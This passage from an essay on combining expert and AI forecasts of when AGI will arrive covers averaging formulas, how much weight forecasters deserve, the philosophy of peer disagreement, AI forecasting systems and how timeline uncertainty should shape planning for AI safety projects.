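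He also tried raising every probability below a chosen lower limit to that limit, and lowering every probability above a chosen upper limit to that limit. With limits of 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds gave roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean. So using the ordinary mean on these data amounts to treating anyone who says 1% or 0.1% as having said 10%. He considers that a drastic correction, since respondents were asked for their 10% and 90% dates. But he didn't use milder limits for his main result, because the result depends heavily on which limits the analyst picks.

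He combines the two questions partly because they are nearly the same and partly because readers will remember only one date whatever the analyst does. If there are two, readers can choose the one they like. Of the seven papers he found that quoted either date, six gave only the earlier one.

He is most confident that reports should show how far respondents disagree, which reporting only the year 2073 would hide. Even for 2103, the middle half of their probabilities runs from 25% to 100%. The choice of formula is another reason to report a range and not just a middle date, because for each question separately, the older method and his reach 50% in about the same year, but the mean spreads the probability over a longer period than the median.

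### Whose forecast should count for more

All these formulas can give some people more weight than others. The table shows what happens to the three forecasts for 2035 if one person counts twice.

| Who counts twice | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% | 18% |
| The person who said 1% | 26% | 9% |
| The person who said 20% | 30% | 18% |
| The person who said 80% | 45% | 31% |

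Technical expertise is the most obvious reason to give someone's forecast extra weight, but its value varies by subject. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political and economic predictions from experts. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that these experts did barely better than random guessing. AI specialists have done better in their own field, beating superforecasters on several questions about AI test scores. Knowing how models learn helps more with predicting the next models than with predicting when a robot will be cheaper than a plumber, and a forecast of HLMI requires both predictions.

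A forecaster's record is better evidence than a job title, but it is easy to give a few good forecasts too much weight. Suppose one person gave a 30% chance to each of four results that AI then achieved, and another gave each 10%. If the results were unrelated, the first person's forecasts fit the facts 81 times as well (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and a reader who had trusted both equally should give that person about 99% of the weight. But if a single development, such as better language models, produced all four results, the first person's forecasts fit only about 3 times as well and should get about 75% of the weight.

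Most forecasters' errors about AI since 2022 look like the second case. The company leaders Todd ranks highest may therefore deserve credit for only one correct belief, that the fast trend would continue.

A good forecasting record in one subject may also not carry over to another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 and found that the technical forecasts held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo thinks these subjects will increasingly determine how AI develops. If so, the people who were best at extending trends in test scores will lose part of their advantage, for example in judging whether governments will slow AI down.

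A forecaster's record can show how to correct their forecasts as well as how much to trust them. Tammet and colleagues show that if someone's past answers were always too extreme, with log odds twice as large as they should have been, halving the log odds is the exact correction. This is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so an answer of 80%, which has odds of 4, is corrected to odds of 2, or 67%.

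Money and reputation give people on both sides reasons to exaggerate. A chief executive who predicts AGI soon may attract investors and staff. LeCun runs a company that builds an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. Kokotajlo is best known for a scenario set in 2027, and Brooks publishes a yearly review of his sceptical predictions. Either might find it awkward to change his mind, though Kokotajlo has done so several times. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence that other people can check, but not to ignore the forecasts, because nearly everyone who knows the subject well has some stake in it.

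The most neglected question is how many of the forecasts are independent. If the errors of n equally accurate forecasters have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred forecasters are equivalent to about two independent ones. The safety leaders who attended the same 2026 summit read much of the same research, and many of them know one another, so their 59 answers may amount to only a few independent ones. Sceptics' errors may also be correlated if they all base their forecasts on the slow spread of electricity and self-driving cars.

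Arguments can overlap, just as forecasters can. Suppose there are ten arguments that AGI will arrive by 2035, and any one of them would be enough if its premises were true. Each depends on computing power continuing to grow, which has a 70% chance, and on a separate premise of its own, which has a 50% chance. Each argument therefore has a 35% chance of holding. Treating the arguments as independent gives a 99% chance that at least one holds. But all ten fail if computing power stops growing, so the true figure can't exceed 70%. Tammet and colleagues recommend tracking which premises the arguments share, so that each premise counts once.

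Old forecasts should be adjusted for what the forecasters didn't know. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore it. The 2023 ESPAI respondents are in her position, since they answered before AI proved any famous conjectures and before METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic. A reader who trusts their judgment should ask what they would say now, which is probably something earlier than 2073. Averaging their old answers can't show how much earlier.

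### When equally good judges disagree

According to the equal weight view in philosophy, when someone you consider as good a judge as yourself has studied the same evidence and reached a different conclusion, you should give that conclusion as much weight as your own. Elga defends this view with arguments drawn partly from David Christensen.

Elga's main argument uses a horse race. You and a friend are equally good at judging close finishes. You think Horse A won, and she thinks Horse B did. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right. Then after a long series of such disagreements, without ever learning the results, you could conclude that you had been right in most of them and were therefore the better judge. That is absurd, because all you have learned is that the two of you disagree.

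The view allows you to give some opinions more weight than others, depending on how likely you would have thought each person was to be right before working through the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose you and a friend split a modest restaurant bill, and she says each person owes $280 while you get $28. You can trust your own answer, because you would have expected beforehand that an absurd-looking answer would be the wrong one.

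Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, replies that the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose two people study the same facts, and one becomes 80% confident of a claim while the other becomes 20% confident. If the facts really support 20%, Kelly finds it implausible that both should move to 50%. He also describes two people who reach 70% and 90% by misreading evidence that supports only 30%. If they split the difference, they arrive at 80%, which is then the reasonable answer according to the equal weight view. On Kelly's "total evidence view", other people's opinions are part of the evidence, but the original facts still count.

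Two researchers might know the same papers and respect each other's judgment, yet one gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance and the other gives it 70%. Under Elga's equal weight view, both should move to about 40%. Kelly would have them go back to the papers, and whoever had read them correctly could stay closer to their original number. Kelly's approach is hard to follow because both researchers will think they read the papers correctly. Elga's is also hard to follow, because experts disagree about nearly every interesting question and his view seems to require giving up almost every firm opinion.

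Elga denies that his view has this result. In a messy dispute, people who disagree about one thing usually disagree about many connected things. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects it after 2100 probably also disagree about whether benchmarks measure anything important and whether AI is speeding up research. Each may then have reason to doubt that the other is an equally good judge of the subject. But that reason is only as good as their own views on the connected questions, so this argument can become an excuse for ignoring everyone on the other side.

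The philosophers' dispute makes little difference to a reader who hasn't studied the evidence, because Kelly agrees that someone who knows only what a group of equally reliable people think should give each of them equal weight. The two views differ once the reader knows some of the facts. For example, a forecast from 2024 that assumed language models could never produce new mathematics lost its main support in 2026. On Kelly's view, a reader can discount it for that reason, however many respected people still hold it. Elga could accept this too if those people don't know about the new results, but not if they have considered them and still disagree.

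### AI forecasters

Readers can now also ask an AI system. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that an AI superforecaster is usually an ordinary leading model with a program around it that guides it through a long research process. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that such models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest run by Metaculus. (He works with a company that makes one of these systems.)

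On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford reports these scores:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| Language models with no special tuning | Over 61 |

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones in 2026, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. All the scores are also far from 100.

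This skill may not extend to predicting the date of AGI. Many timelines are conditional, for example on nobody slowing AI down. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Policymakers often have an even harder question, which is whether a law would cause a delay, not just whether delays tend to happen in countries that pass such laws. The institute tests how well AI systems answer causal questions with a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay a game with one thing changed and see what difference it makes.

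The most relevant weakness of AI forecasting systems is in predicting AI progress itself. Alexander says top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it did so within months. The AI systems may have learned this mistake from the human forecasters, since they read the same articles and published forecasts. Many of the systems also run on the same few models, so agreement among ten of them may be little more evidence than a single forecast.

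An AI forecaster is therefore useful for questions that will be settled within a year or so, such as the next record on a benchmark or a vote on an AI law. Its answers can inform a longer-range forecast. On when AGI will arrive, its forecast deserves at most the weight of one more well-read forecaster with no record on the question. Harford adds that much of the value of forecasting comes from thinking a problem through, which someone who just asks a machine for a number doesn't do.

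### Which dates to plan for

A decision depends on the value of the possible outcomes as well as on the combined probability. Suppose a group that works on AI safety has to choose between two projects. The slow one trains new specialists and finishes in 2035. It is worth 100 points if AGI hasn't arrived by then and nothing if it has. The quick one finishes next year and is worth 60 points either way. The slow project is the better choice if the chance of AGI by 2035 is below 40%. In the example with three forecasters, it is therefore the better choice whether the group uses the mean (34%), the median (20%) or the geometric mean of odds (18%). Tammet and colleagues make the same general point, that formulas with quite different results can still lead to the same decision.

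People who want to plan for short dates object that work matters more if AGI comes early. Fewer people will have studied the dangers, and governments will be less prepared, so each contribution makes more difference. Suppose the quick project is worth 120 points if AGI arrives by 2035 and 60 if it doesn't. The slow project is now better only if the chance is below 25%, and the choice of formula decides the matter:

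| Formula | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Slow project | Quick project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 18% | 82 | 71 |
| Median | 20% | 80 | 72 |
| Mean | 34% | 66 | 80 |

Early dates are also easier to plan for, because the companies, laws and technology will probably be much like today's. Work done for an early date often stays useful if AGI arrives later. If researchers build a good test for dangerous abilities in 2027, it could still help in 2040. A research field that only matures in 2040 will be no help if AGI arrives in 2029.

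One reason to plan for the whole range of dates is that even Lifland's August forecast left a 10% chance that fully automated coding would take until after October 2070. Some of the most valuable projects, such as founding an organisation or building up a field, need many years, and their benefits can keep growing long after they start. If everyone who worries about AI works only on projects that can finish by 2028, and advanced AI arrives much later, nobody will have done the slower work that there was time for. By 2040 different companies may lead the field and different countries may make the best chips, so a plan that depends on persuading today's chief executives could be worthless. People who keep warning about a particular year may also lose the public's trust if it passes without advanced AI arriving, even if they only gave it a 30% chance.

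A large group can avoid much of this disagreement because it doesn't have to choose one date. The first few people on a project usually achieve more than the hundredth, so it makes sense for some to prepare for 2028 while others do work that will produce results in 2045. An individual can't spread the risk as much, and should also consider which kind of work they are better at.

Governments can also spread their efforts across possible dates, but a minister who hears that both 2029 and 2060 are credible may plan for whichever is more convenient, or wait until the experts agree, which may not happen until AGI is nearly here. A government that accepted Erdil's forecast, with a median of 2040 and a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, would need emergency plans within two years, as well as institutions that could still do their job in the 2040s.
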